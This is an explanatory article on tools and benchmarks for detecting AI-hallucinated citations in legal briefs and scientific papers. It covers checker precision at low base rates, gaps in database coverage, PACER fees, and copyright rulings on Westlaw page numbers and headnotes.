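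Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes another way to constrain the model. The developers of Mellea-LRC write the conditions an answer must meet as ordinary code, and the software queries the model again until an answer meets them. The tool is open source, checks both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim, and takes about eight minutes per document. The team tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures. Code can enforce the form of an answer and could confirm that a quoted passage exists, but it can't check whether the model has understood the passage.

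### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues at Princeton built LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems do all of these checks. It consists of 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could use chatbots to write them. Liu's group inserted errors into half of these excerpts. Language models wrote the other 300 texts for an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues (2024). Each of these states a case's holding, which is the legal rule the case establishes. Liu's group checked all 300 against Westlaw and found only 42 to be correct.

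| Error | Number | How the group produced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent case | 158 | Made up a reporter and chose the volume and page at random |
| Wrong case name | 189 | Swapped the name or the citation for that of another real case |
| Wrong pincite | 177 | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same opinion |
| Misquotation | 167 | Had a language model replace one or two words with synonyms |
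| Misrepresented content | 416 | Had a language model alter the legal rule, and added the false holdings from the earlier study |

When the group swapped a name or invented a citation, they did so throughout the brief, so that a system could not detect the error by comparing it with a correct citation elsewhere. The altered rules are plausible. In one example, the group changed a rule that appeals courts decide a question afresh into a rule that they defer to the trial judge. A second legal expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresentations and agreed with the label for 95% of them.

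Some of the benchmark's invented errors are easier to detect than real ones. One uses a reporter that does not exist, "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a lookup service can reject the citation without searching for the case. Chatbots often attach an invented case to a real reporter instead. The benchmark's misquotations are probably harder to detect than most real ones, because they differ from the source by only a word or two.

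The agent gets up to 30 steps for each text. At each step it chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching the web or reading part of an opinion. Its instructions are to pick the action that should reduce its uncertainty the most. This idea comes from a branch of statistics called Bayesian experimental design, but here the language model estimates the reduction instead of calculating it.

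The agent also keeps a written record of every citation, quotation and legal claim in the text, and marks each as correct, false or pending. It updates the record after every action. The group tried another design, called Reflexion, which lost track of its decisions over long sequences of actions.

In one example of the record in use, an excerpt attributes two phrases, "swallow the final judgment rule" and "institutional costs", to *Mohawk* at 130 S. Ct. 608–09. The agent's first lookup failed because no case begins at page 608. It then tried page 599, found *Mohawk*, marked the case as real and fetched the opinion. It marked both quotations as correct but left the pincite pending, because the text had no page markers. At step 28 a web search found other documents with page numbers, and the agent finished without flagging the pincite. This was perhaps too generous, because one of the search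 results seems to place the first phrase on page 605 and only the second on page 608.

The group tested the systems on 390 of the 1,300 texts. They ran their own agent with five different models and also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with the model Opus 4.8.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, Princeton agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
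| Qwen3.6-27B, Princeton agent | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Princeton agent | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Princeton agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Princeton agent | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 without the agent | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about three in five of its flags were wrong. Some of those false alarms concerned real cases missing from CourtListener. About a quarter of Claude Code's flags were wrong, and it missed more than a third of the errors. Without the tools, GPT-5's recall was 26 percentage points lower.

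Recall also varied greatly by type of error.

| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The paper has no matching table for precision because the systems' flags did not identify the type of error. The paper replaces the earlier GPT-5 figures in the group's companion post, including a recall of 18.2% on pincites.

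The poor result on pincites is partly due to missing page numbers, because 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbering. Claude Code's 3.6% may be due more to its tools than to the model. It read opinions through a general connector to CourtListener, which may not have supplied the page markers that the Princeton software adds.

GPT-5's percentages are consistent with it missing 49 of 314 errors in the test set: 25 wrong pincites, 22 misrepresentations and two misquotations. The group attributes 36.7% of the misses to the step limit, which the agent reached in 29.5% of its runs. The agent wasted many steps on repeated searches. It looked up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of runs, and sometimes searched again, in slightly different words, for a passage it had already found. If the second search failed, the agent could become less confident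 in a correct verdict.

Another 30.6% of the misses came from unreliable output. The agent gave its answer in the wrong format, stopped before it had checked everything or overlooked text that belonged to a citation. A higher step limit would probably prevent some of the misses in the first group, but not these.

Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the best current system could do. The texts were also short, with a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 still took 15.3 steps on average. The longest brief the group collected has more than 1,000 citations.

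### Claims about New York decisions

On LePhantomCite, an agent can fail because it never finds the right text. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, avoided this problem by giving each model the whole opinion and one claim about it. Their benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. Each claim imitates an explanatory parenthetical, the short note in which a lawyer says what a cited case held or why it matters.

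A language model wrote 849 claims that the opinions support, using parentheticals from real briefs as examples. It then altered these claims to produce about 1,700 that the opinions refute and about 850 that they neither support nor refute, labelled "not found". A refuted claim might reverse the outcome, remove a condition or credit the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge. A not-found claim might add a plausible filing date or a precedent that the opinion never mentions.

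The seven models tested were right on 81% to 97% of the claims. Demir and Canbaz argue that accuracy hides the most dangerous mistake, which is to accept a claim that the source does not support. They measure it with the false entailment rate:

FER = P(model answers "supported" | the claim is refuted or not found)

The rate ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 19.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini may have done best partly because the same model appears to have written the claims.

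All seven models were more likely to accept a not-found claim than a refuted one (15.4% against 4.3% overall). They did worst on claims with an added precedent, averaging 72% accuracy. Among the refuted claims, they did worst when the alteration confused the majority with the dissent (86% accuracy).

To find out why, Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. In many cases, the models had apparently relied on what they already knew about the law. One claim describes an appeal as "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a), the section on that offence, without describing the offence in words. Most models answered "supported", which the benchmark counts as an error.

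That label is debatable. A lawyer who described the case this way would be right about the statute, and a judge would probably not object. The stricter standard makes sense for a checker that must not fill gaps from memory, because doing so would also let it accept a rule that is good law but comes from another case. Still, some of the measured error depends on how much background knowledge a reader is allowed to use.

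The models often failed on different claims. At least three of the seven models failed on each of 290 claims, but all seven failed on only eight. Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, for example by majority vote, but they don't report testing this.

### Support in scientific papers

Medical researchers have measured how often authors misrepresent the sources they cite. They call these mistakes quotation errors, although most involve no quoted words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 statements against the sources cited for them. They estimate that 16.9% had quotation errors (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

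About half of the errors were major (8.0% of all statements), which usually means the source did not support the claim at all. One paper made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. Another 7.8% of statements had minor errors, such as a reference to "42 patients" where the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review article for a finding from someone else's research.

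The statements date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all are older than ChatGPT, and the error rate did not improve over that time. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, put the total much higher, at 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. But that analysis mostly counted errors per reference, and papers often cite a reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas applied their newer method to the 28 older studies, they got 17.0%.

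The results behind these averages vary widely. The authors calculate that a new study of the same kind could find anything from 5% to 46%. Part of this variation must come from the raters. In the seven studies that reported agreement between raters, the average kappa was a respectable 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The one study in the earlier review that reported minor errors separately found a kappa of only 0.26 for them.

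Jergas and Baethge give an example of the choices raters face. A paper might state that psychiatrists have long debated some question and cite two contributions to the debate, neither of which says that the debate has been long. Jergas and Baethge accepted such citations, but a stricter rater or program would not.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a group in Grenoble, tests automated citation checking in science. Its dataset, VeriCite, pairs 1,453 citing sentences, mainly about machine learning, with passages from the cited papers. 504 of the sentences are correct, and the rest contain nine types of error, which annotators created by distorting correct sentences. Two annotators independently labelled a sample, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 on 15 sentences from one source and 0.63 on 49 from the other.

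The group asked eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name the exact type of error, and scored the results for each type by F1. The models did very well when the passage contained no support for the claim (0.92 to 0.99). They did badly when the sentence stretched a specific finding into a general one (0.28 to 0.53), or when the passage supported only part of the claim (0.19 to 0.43). They were also weak on wrong names, apparently because they tended to use background knowledge to correct the name before judging the sentence. Background knowledge also interfered in the case of the New York traffic offence.

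When models only have to judge whether a citation is correct or incorrect, the reported scores rise to between 92% and 97% for those that reason before answering. These figures may be unreliable, because they conflict with others in the same paper. Each score is the average of two F1 values, one for correct citations and one for incorrect ones. Qwen-3.6-Plus has an F1 of 0.86 on correct citations, so its average can't exceed 93% even with a perfect F1 on incorrect ones, but the paper reports 96.4%.

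Missing support was the easiest error to detect in VeriCite and the hardest in PARCEL. This is likely because PARCEL's claims share the cited opinion's subject and vocabulary, while many of VeriCite's unsupported claims probably have little to do with the cited passage. The Grenoble group found a real example of an unrelated citation in a paper on electronic devices that cites a study of moth pheromones.

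Another of their real examples is closer to the cases that are difficult for models. Researchers who had held three focus groups called this "a number recommended in recently published studies". One of those studies was a survey of 220 papers, in which the number of focus groups ranged from one to 96, and it recommended no number. The researchers who did the survey later assessed 205 articles that cited it, and found that 50.7% of those they included had presented its description of common practice as advice.

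## How often a flag is right

A checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right, falls when wrong citations are rare. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, and even there three in five of the GPT-5 agent's flags were false. In most reference lists, probably under 1% of citations are wrong, so the share of false flags would likely be higher.

### The effect of the base rate

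The base rate, p, is the share of all citations checked that are bad. Let R be the checker's recall and F its false-positive rate. Out of N citations, the checker correctly flags RpN bad ones and wrongly flags F(1 − p)N good ones, so

precision = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p))

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, as a citation checker and measured a recall of 0.906 and a false-positive rate of 0.154. If the model checked 10,000 references and 2% were bad, it would flag 181 of the 200 bad references and 1,509 of the 9,800 good ones, so about 11% of its flags would be right. If only 0.14% were bad, the rate from İlter's re-audit, it would flag 13 of the 14 bad references and 1,538 good ones, so under 1% of its flags would be right.

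Kim and colleagues treat a rate of 2% as realistic for a conference, though they acknowledge that published findings support only a rough estimate. That rate is close to Zhao and colleagues' highest estimate, which is for SSRN. If the rate were 0.39%, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, about 2% of Opus 4.7's flags would be right.

The same formula can be written as odds:

odds that a flag is right = (R / F) × p / (1 − p)

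Checkers therefore rank in the same order by R/F at any base rate. The odds form also gives the rule of thumb that most flags are wrong unless the false-positive rate is about as low as the base rate. At a base rate of 0.14%, even a checker that catches every bad reference must flag fewer than about one in 700 good references for most of its flags to be right.

An editor is more likely to think in terms of papers. The lowest false-positive rate of any system in HALLMARK is 0.037. If errors are independent, the chance that a paper with 50 good references gets at least one false flag is

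1 − (1 − 0.037)^50 ≈ 0.85

Opus 4.7, with a false-positive rate of 15.4%, would wrongly flag seven or eight references in such a paper. A checker would need a rate of about 0.2% to bring the chance of any false flag down to 10%. These figures treat errors as independent, but a paper that cites one poorly indexed work often cites several. More papers therefore have no false flags than if errors were independent, and the others have more false flags each.

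### What HALLMARK measured

Kim's group published HALLMARK in July 2026 and has since revised it. The benchmark has 2,526 references in BibTeX, a file format for reference lists. Of these, 1,036 are correct, and nearly all of the correct ones cite papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The rest have errors of 14 types, from an invented DOI to a title with one wrong word ("Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need"). The group made most of the bad references by altering real ones, and only 108 come from real incidents.

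Most of the systems tested are language models that judged each reference from memory. The table shows some results on a set of 1,119 references, with precision calculated for two base rates.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.14% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
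| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Opus 4.7 catch about the same share of bad references, but DeepSeek wrongly flags more than four times as many good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best precision but misses half of the errors.

The acceptable rate of false flags depends on how much trouble each one causes. Kim and colleagues recommend a low false-positive rate when reviewers' time is the main constraint, as in a conference audit. They would accept more false flags where missing a fabrication would be much worse than making an extra check. An author checking a reference list before submission can also accept more of them, since dismissing a false flag takes a minute and nobody has been accused.

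Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, and the rates were unstable even for a single model. Kim's group ran Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026, with the same prompt and settings. Its recall rose from 75.2% to 90.6% and its false-positive rate from 7.2% to 15.4%, which the group attributes to changes in the service behind the model's name. At a 2% base rate, its precision would have been about 18% in May and 11% in September. Prompt wording also affects the rates, and on a sample of 150 references, a terser prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21%. A journal that tests its checker only before adopting it could easily see a different error rate a few months later.

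Combining several models by vote, which Demir and Canbaz suggested for checking legal claims, helped little here. When flagging a reference required at least seven of twelve models to agree, recall was 77.9% and the false-positive rate 19.1%, a worse ratio than Opus 4.7 alone. Requiring eleven of the twelve cut the false-positive rate to 4.7%, but recall fell to 49.5%. The models tend to be wrong about the same references. In a separate exercise, three models judged 52 real papers that the benchmark had at first mislabelled as hallucinated. The majority vote was right on only a third of them, compared with 97.5% of 80 references from real incidents.

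### Why database lookups raised false alarms

Kim's group let GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up to five database lookups for each reference instead of relying on memory. Recall rose to between 97% and 99%, but the false-positive rates were between 43% and 48%. GPT-5.1's rate had already been 41% without lookups, while Sonnet's more than tripled from 12.7%.

The agents tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match for it. Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv cover different parts of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from at least one of them. To test this explanation, the group searched all three databases for every title and applied three rules to the same results.

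| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if at least two have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule cuts false flags by a factor of 15 but misses three-quarters of the bad references, because a title search can't detect a reference that gives a real title with the wrong authors or venue. A checker also needs to look for contradictions. Bibtex-updater, a rule-based program by one of HALLMARK's authors, flags a reference if every source lacks it or if a record contradicts it. It caught 82.0% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the valid ones. If 2% of references were bad, about 25% of its flags would be right.

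Letting a language model decide based on the program's findings worked less well. GPT-5.1 had a false-positive rate of 14.4% and caught only 48% of references with another paper's authors, while the program alone had caught 98.5%. The model apparently dismissed many of the mismatches as database errors.

### The two-stage cascade

The best results in HALLMARK come from a cascade in which bibtex-updater checks every reference and passes only those it can't settle to a language model that can look references up. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade had a recall of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. That implies that 35% of its flags would be right at a 2% base rate, and 3.6% at a 0.14% base rate.

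Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's list of error types, so they leave the cascade out of their ranking and call its score an upper bound. They also note that a good reference had to appear in at least two databases to enter the benchmark, which favours checkers that look references up.

The second stage changed little in this test, probably for that reason. Bibtex-updater passed 237 of the 1,119 references to Sonnet, which cleared two, labelled 151 hallucinated and left 84 undecided. The group counted the undecided ones as flags, so flagging all 237 would have given almost the same score.

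The cascade did worse on biomedical references. Bibtex-updater gave no verdict on 71% of the good ones, and the full cascade wrongly flagged 18.9% of them. At a 2% base rate, its precision falls to about 10%, about the same as that of Opus 4.7 working from memory on machine-learning papers.

### Who receives the false flags

Language models often flag a paper because it is newer than their training data. Kim's group repeated the test with 300 good references to papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, and eight of the twelve models had rates between 59% and 89%. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 12% and 7%, about the same as on older papers in runs from the same month. Both were among the newest models tested, so they may have seen some of these papers in training.

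Results were worse on 35 preprints from February 2026, which were newer than any of the models' training data. Fifteen of 18 checkers flagged all 35. In a separate set of biomedical references from 2026, the stated reason for 89% of the models' false flags was the date, for example that 2026 was in the future.

A reminder in the prompt that the models' knowledge has a cutoff date reduced these errors, but mostly because the models often declined to answer. GPT-5.1 no longer flagged any of the good recent papers, but it declined to judge 94% of the recent references and 53% of the older ones.

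The false-positive rate also varied by conference. Averaged over 18 checkers, it was 44% for ICML papers, 36% for ICLR and 32% for NeurIPS, compared with 13% for AAAI and 9% for CVPR. Kim and colleagues link this to missing identifiers. All of the good references to AAAI and CVPR papers have a DOI, and none of those to ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS papers do. With only five conferences, it is hard to separate the effect of DOIs from that of other differences. When the group deleted the DOIs from a sample of references, the false-positive rate did not change for Gemini 2.5 Flash and rose by only three percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2. That experiment did not include GPT-5.1 or the agents, which varied most between conferences.

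These rates describe the cited papers, but a flag counts against whoever cites them. An author in a fast-moving field who cites many recent preprints would therefore face the most false accusations.

### Tests on whole documents and real errors

HALLMARK supplies each reference as a clean, structured entry. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools, giving them whole PDFs where they could, so their results also reflect mistakes in extracting the references. The table gives each tool's precision in their test, where 32% of the references were bad, and what it would be if only 2% were bad.

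| Tool | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% | 4.3% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% | 3.8% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% | 3.8% |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% | 3.8% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% | 1.9% |

HalRef did no better than flagging references at random. Badalova and Mayr blame the false flags on PDF extraction, sensitivity to BibTeX formatting, limited databases, query restrictions and components that users must configure themselves. The test covered only three documents, and one of them supplied 26 of the 33 bad references, so the differences between the four better tools may not mean much.

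Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a larger test set in *CiteAudit*, which is also the name of their checker. The set's 3,356 citations include 467 bad ones from real manuscripts. Tong and colleagues tested CiteAnchor on it and tabulated the results alongside those Shi's group had published.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
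| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.9% | 1.9% | 87.5% | 46.9% |
| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.3% | 4.2% | 75.1% | 27.5% |
| CiteAudit, as published | 95.1% | 5.2% | 74.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna from memory | 25.7% | 1.9% | 69.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% | 46.0% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% | 31.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% | 21.0% | 3.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% | 19.9% | 3.0% |

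In a test on real errors, CiteAnchor had a false-positive rate of 1.9%, about half that of HALLMARK's cascade. At that rate, it would still wrongly flag at least one reference in about 61% of papers with 50 correct references. The best scores for both CiteAnchor and CiteAudit were reported by their own developers. When Tong's group ran CiteAudit's released software with a different model, its recall was 18 points lower than the published figure.

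Shi's group has published two sets of results for CiteAudit. In one, the system catches all 467 bad citations and wrongly flags 100 good ones. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* repeated the claim that it caught all 467. In the other set, which Tong and colleagues quote, the system catches 444 and wrongly flags 149. This set appears to be the later one, because it corrects a GPT-5.2 row that previously added up to one citation too many.

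A checker's false-positive rate on one set of good references may not carry over to another. Shi's group also made a test set by altering real references. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 good references in that set, but 48% of the good ones in the set with real errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of the good references in the first set and 26% in the second. Shi's group does not explain these differences, which make it risky to apply any of the rates above to a new collection.

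### Flags in use

GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, claims that its citation checker is more than 99% accurate (Fortune, 2026). Accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. At a base rate of 0.39%, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.6% accurate. On the CiteAudit test set, where errors are more common, GPTZero's accuracy was 56%.

In December 2025, GPTZero used its own citation checker to scan 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The software flagged 90 of them for at least one citation that seemed not to exist, and human checkers confirmed a fabricated citation in 50. So 56% of the flagged papers were rightly flagged, according to GPTZero's figures.

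The 40 unconfirmed papers are 16% of the 250 in which nobody confirmed a fabrication. If each paper had 50 references and errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.35% per reference would produce that result. At the 47% rate measured on the CiteAudit set, almost every paper would have been flagged. The most likely reason for the gap is that GPTZero counted only citations that seemed not to exist, while CiteAudit's test also includes wrong details in references to real works. The software may also have changed.

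The 56% also depends on a high base rate, since one in six of the sampled papers had a confirmed fabrication. GPTZero found fabrications in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or about 1%. If the tool caught every affected paper there and wrongly flagged the same 16% of the others, only about 6% of the flagged papers would contain a fabrication.

A search of the computing education literature produced a similar figure, although for references instead of papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) started with 113,588 references and used automated matching and some manual screening to narrow them down to 464 candidates. After searching for each one, the group confirmed 30 as hallucinated, or 6.5%. Many false leads came from errors in the publisher's data. Of 828 references that the group examined because the listed authors seemed wrong, 229 were correct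 in the published PDF. In one record, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

The *Lancet* audit had a precision of 91% at a far lower base rate. Topaz and colleagues had three reviewers judge 500 entries without seeing the system's verdict. The reviewers' kappa was 0.71, which Topaz and colleagues describe as agreement in about seven of every ten cases. The raw agreement must have been higher, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance.

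If 9% of its 4,046 flags are wrong, the system wrongly flagged about 364 of the 97.1 million references, or fewer than four in a million. Its filters and title searches kept false flags this rare, but each step probably also let some fabricated references through.

These figures should not be used to rank the tools, because they differ in what was counted and in how common errors were.

| Source of the figure | What was counted | Share known to be bad | Flags that were right |
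| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badalova and Mayr, five tools | References | 32% | 31% to 51% |
| GPTZero on the CiteAudit set | References | 14% | 20% |
| GPTZero's ICLR sample | Papers | 17% | 56% |
| Denny and colleagues' candidates | References | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| *Lancet* audit | References | 0.004% | 91% |

The last two shares are minimums, because nobody checked most of the references by hand.

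### What counts as a bad citation

Precision also depends on which errors a flag is supposed to catch. If a checker flags a reference that lists a real paper under the wrong conference, the flag is correct for a copy editor but a false alarm for someone looking for fabricated citations.

Strict matching produces many false alarms. CiteAudit uses a language model to decide whether a citation agrees with the record found. When Shi's group replaced the model with exact string matching, the system still caught every bad citation, but its precision fell from 86% to 23%.

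In HALLMARK, four of the 14 error types cover references to real works with wrong details, such as a wrong venue or an incomplete author list. These make up about a quarter of the bad references. Kim and colleagues rescored 20 set-ups, counting a flag on any of these four types as a false accusation, and 16 changed rank. The cascade lost first place to bibtex-updater because it flags nearly all such references, while bibtex-updater flags about 60%.

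Even this rescoring is broader than some conferences' rules, because HALLMARK still counts a real paper with swapped authors as a fabrication. ICML's 2026 instructions exclude such a paper, since they count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. In its account of its 2026 review, ICLR also included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information" among hallucinated references. ACL made hallucinated references grounds for rejection without defining them.

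How a bad citation is defined could change CiteAnchor's results even more. Of the 423 bad citations that Tong's group reviewed, all from the CiteAudit set, 171 had no traceable source. If only those 171 counted as bad, CiteAnchor's precision in the test would drop from 87.5% to about 35%, assuming it had flagged bad citations with and without a traceable source equally often. Denny and colleagues also had to choose a definition, for 225 references with errors in the author field, most often missing names. The published scheme they adapted classes such errors as hallucinations. Denny and colleagues counted a reference as a hallucination only if it contained verifiably false information, which excluded most of the 225.

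## Which databases a checker can search, and who can afford them

If a real source is missing from a checker's database, the lookup fails just as it does for a fabricated citation. Such omissions, called coverage gaps, are common in American law. Anyone may copy court judgments, but the most complete collections belong to companies that sell access to them.

### Why American judgments are hard to find in one place

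Copyright does not cover works of the US government, so federal judgments are in the public domain. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claims no rights in them. But the country had few official reporters in its early years, so private firms published many of the judgments, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). One of those firms, West, is now part of Thomson Reuters.

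West's volumes became the standard reference, and lawyers everywhere cited cases by their volume and page numbers. Some courts required this, as Judge Jacobs noted in *Matthew Bender & Company, Inc. v. West Publishing Co* (1998). Under such a rule, litigants have to cite the page numbers West assigned in the books it sells.

West's volumes omit many decisions, because appeals courts designate only some for publication and West prints only a selection of trial court rulings. The unpublished decisions are still public, but lawyers cite them by numbers from Westlaw or its main rival, Lexis, and each company's numbers are of little use outside its own database.

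A free checker can sometimes work around this. The lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* who gave the wrong Westlaw number for *Tinch* also gave a case number, a court and a date, according to Liu and colleagues. A program could use these to look for *Tinch* in public records. It would need access to Westlaw, or a list of Westlaw's numbers, to find that the number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

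The federal courts' archive, PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records), charges 10 cents a page, capped at 30 pages per document, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Electronic Public Access Fee Schedule* (2020). Judicial opinions are exempt, according to a list published by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of California, although Liu and colleagues mention PACER's fees as an obstacle. Users also owe nothing until their charges for a quarter exceed $30.

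Even a search with no matches costs 10 cents, according to the *ECF Release Notes* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. A clerk could run 300 such searches a quarter for free, enough for 15 briefs with 20 citations each. A checking service that ran 100,000 of them would owe $10,000.

On 1 January 2027 the PACER fee will rise to 12 cents a page for five years, to help pay for a more secure system. The quarterly waiver will rise to $40, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Nevada's *Temporary PACER Fee Update* (2026). The free allowance will therefore grow from 300 pages to 333, and only heavy users will pay more. Techdirt's *The Courts’ Solution To Overpriced Court Records* objects that if the courts dropped the fees and logins, they would have no user data to secure. Dropping them would remove only part of the expense, because the money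 will also go towards the courts' case management system.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative and Judicial Developments Affecting Public Access to Court Electronic Records (PACER)* describes two 2021 bills in Congress that would have ended PACER fees for the public and added full-text search. The Senate version would have charged each federal agency a yearly amount based on its PACER fees for 2021.

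The vast majority of American cases are filed in state courts, so free federal records would still not cover them. State courts have no equivalent of PACER, but CourtListener already has state court opinions, and Hicks reports that it will soon add dockets and filings from courts in five states.

### Copyright in page numbers

To let its readers give pincites, a publisher has to show where each page of the West volume begins, a practice called star pagination. Two CD-ROM publishers, Matthew Bender and HyperLaw, asked a court to declare this lawful. In 1998 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed, two to one.

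Jacobs relied on *Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court case about a telephone book. The Court held that someone who compiles facts owns only the original parts of the compilation, such as a creative selection or arrangement, no matter how much work the rest took. West conceded that a computer program set its page breaks automatically, so the page numbers were not original and competitors could copy them.

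West also argued that its arrangement of cases was original and that a user with the page numbers could put the cases back into that order. Jacobs gave two answers. First, West already accepted that competitors could list the first page of every case, which is enough to reconstruct the order, so the inner page breaks revealed nothing more that copyright protects. Second, the discs stored the cases in a different order. A reader could cut up a printed version of the discs and rearrange the cases into West's order, but that would not make the printed version a copy of West's books.

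The ruling did not settle the law for the whole country, because the Eighth Circuit, which covers West's home state of Minnesota, had ruled for West in a 1986 dispute with the owner of Lexis. Jacobs declined to follow that decision because it rewarded West for its labour, which *Feist* no longer allowed. Judge Sweet dissented, arguing that the page numbers were the key to West's whole citation system and that the majority was letting competitors take its commercial value.

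The federal government sided with the competitors. A 1996 antitrust settlement had required Thomson and West to license the page numbers openly, but the U.S. Department of Justice said this did not mean it thought anyone needed a licence.

A companion opinion, *Matthew Bender & Co. v. West Publ'g Co.* (Jacobs, 1998), considered the facts that West adds to each case, such as the lawyers' names, parallel citations and later events like a denied rehearing. The majority found West's choices too routine for copyright to protect. HyperLaw wanted to copy as much as half of the Supreme Court and appeals court decisions that West had published, without West's summaries, partly because it could not get every recent case from the courts. The text was in the public domain, but West was sometimes the only convenient source.

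The publisher of a free database can therefore probably copy West's page breaks, at least in the Second Circuit, but it still needs access to the volumes. A subscription contract may also forbid copying that copyright law allows.

### The ruling on Westlaw's headnotes

Headnotes have more copyright protection. A headnote is a short summary of one point of law in an opinion, written by a West editor and linked to the passage it comes from. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from opinions. It could draw on about ten million opinions, all free of copyright, but needed examples of good answers to train the software.

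ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos for this purpose. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, refused to rule for Thomson Reuters without a trial, as Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* recounts, but in 2025 he largely did so. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the 2025 decision, which concerned 2,243 Westlaw headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that ROSS's use of them was not fair because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a very similar purpose. The court did not consider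 whether West's system of topic numbers is original, because ROSS had not argued the point.

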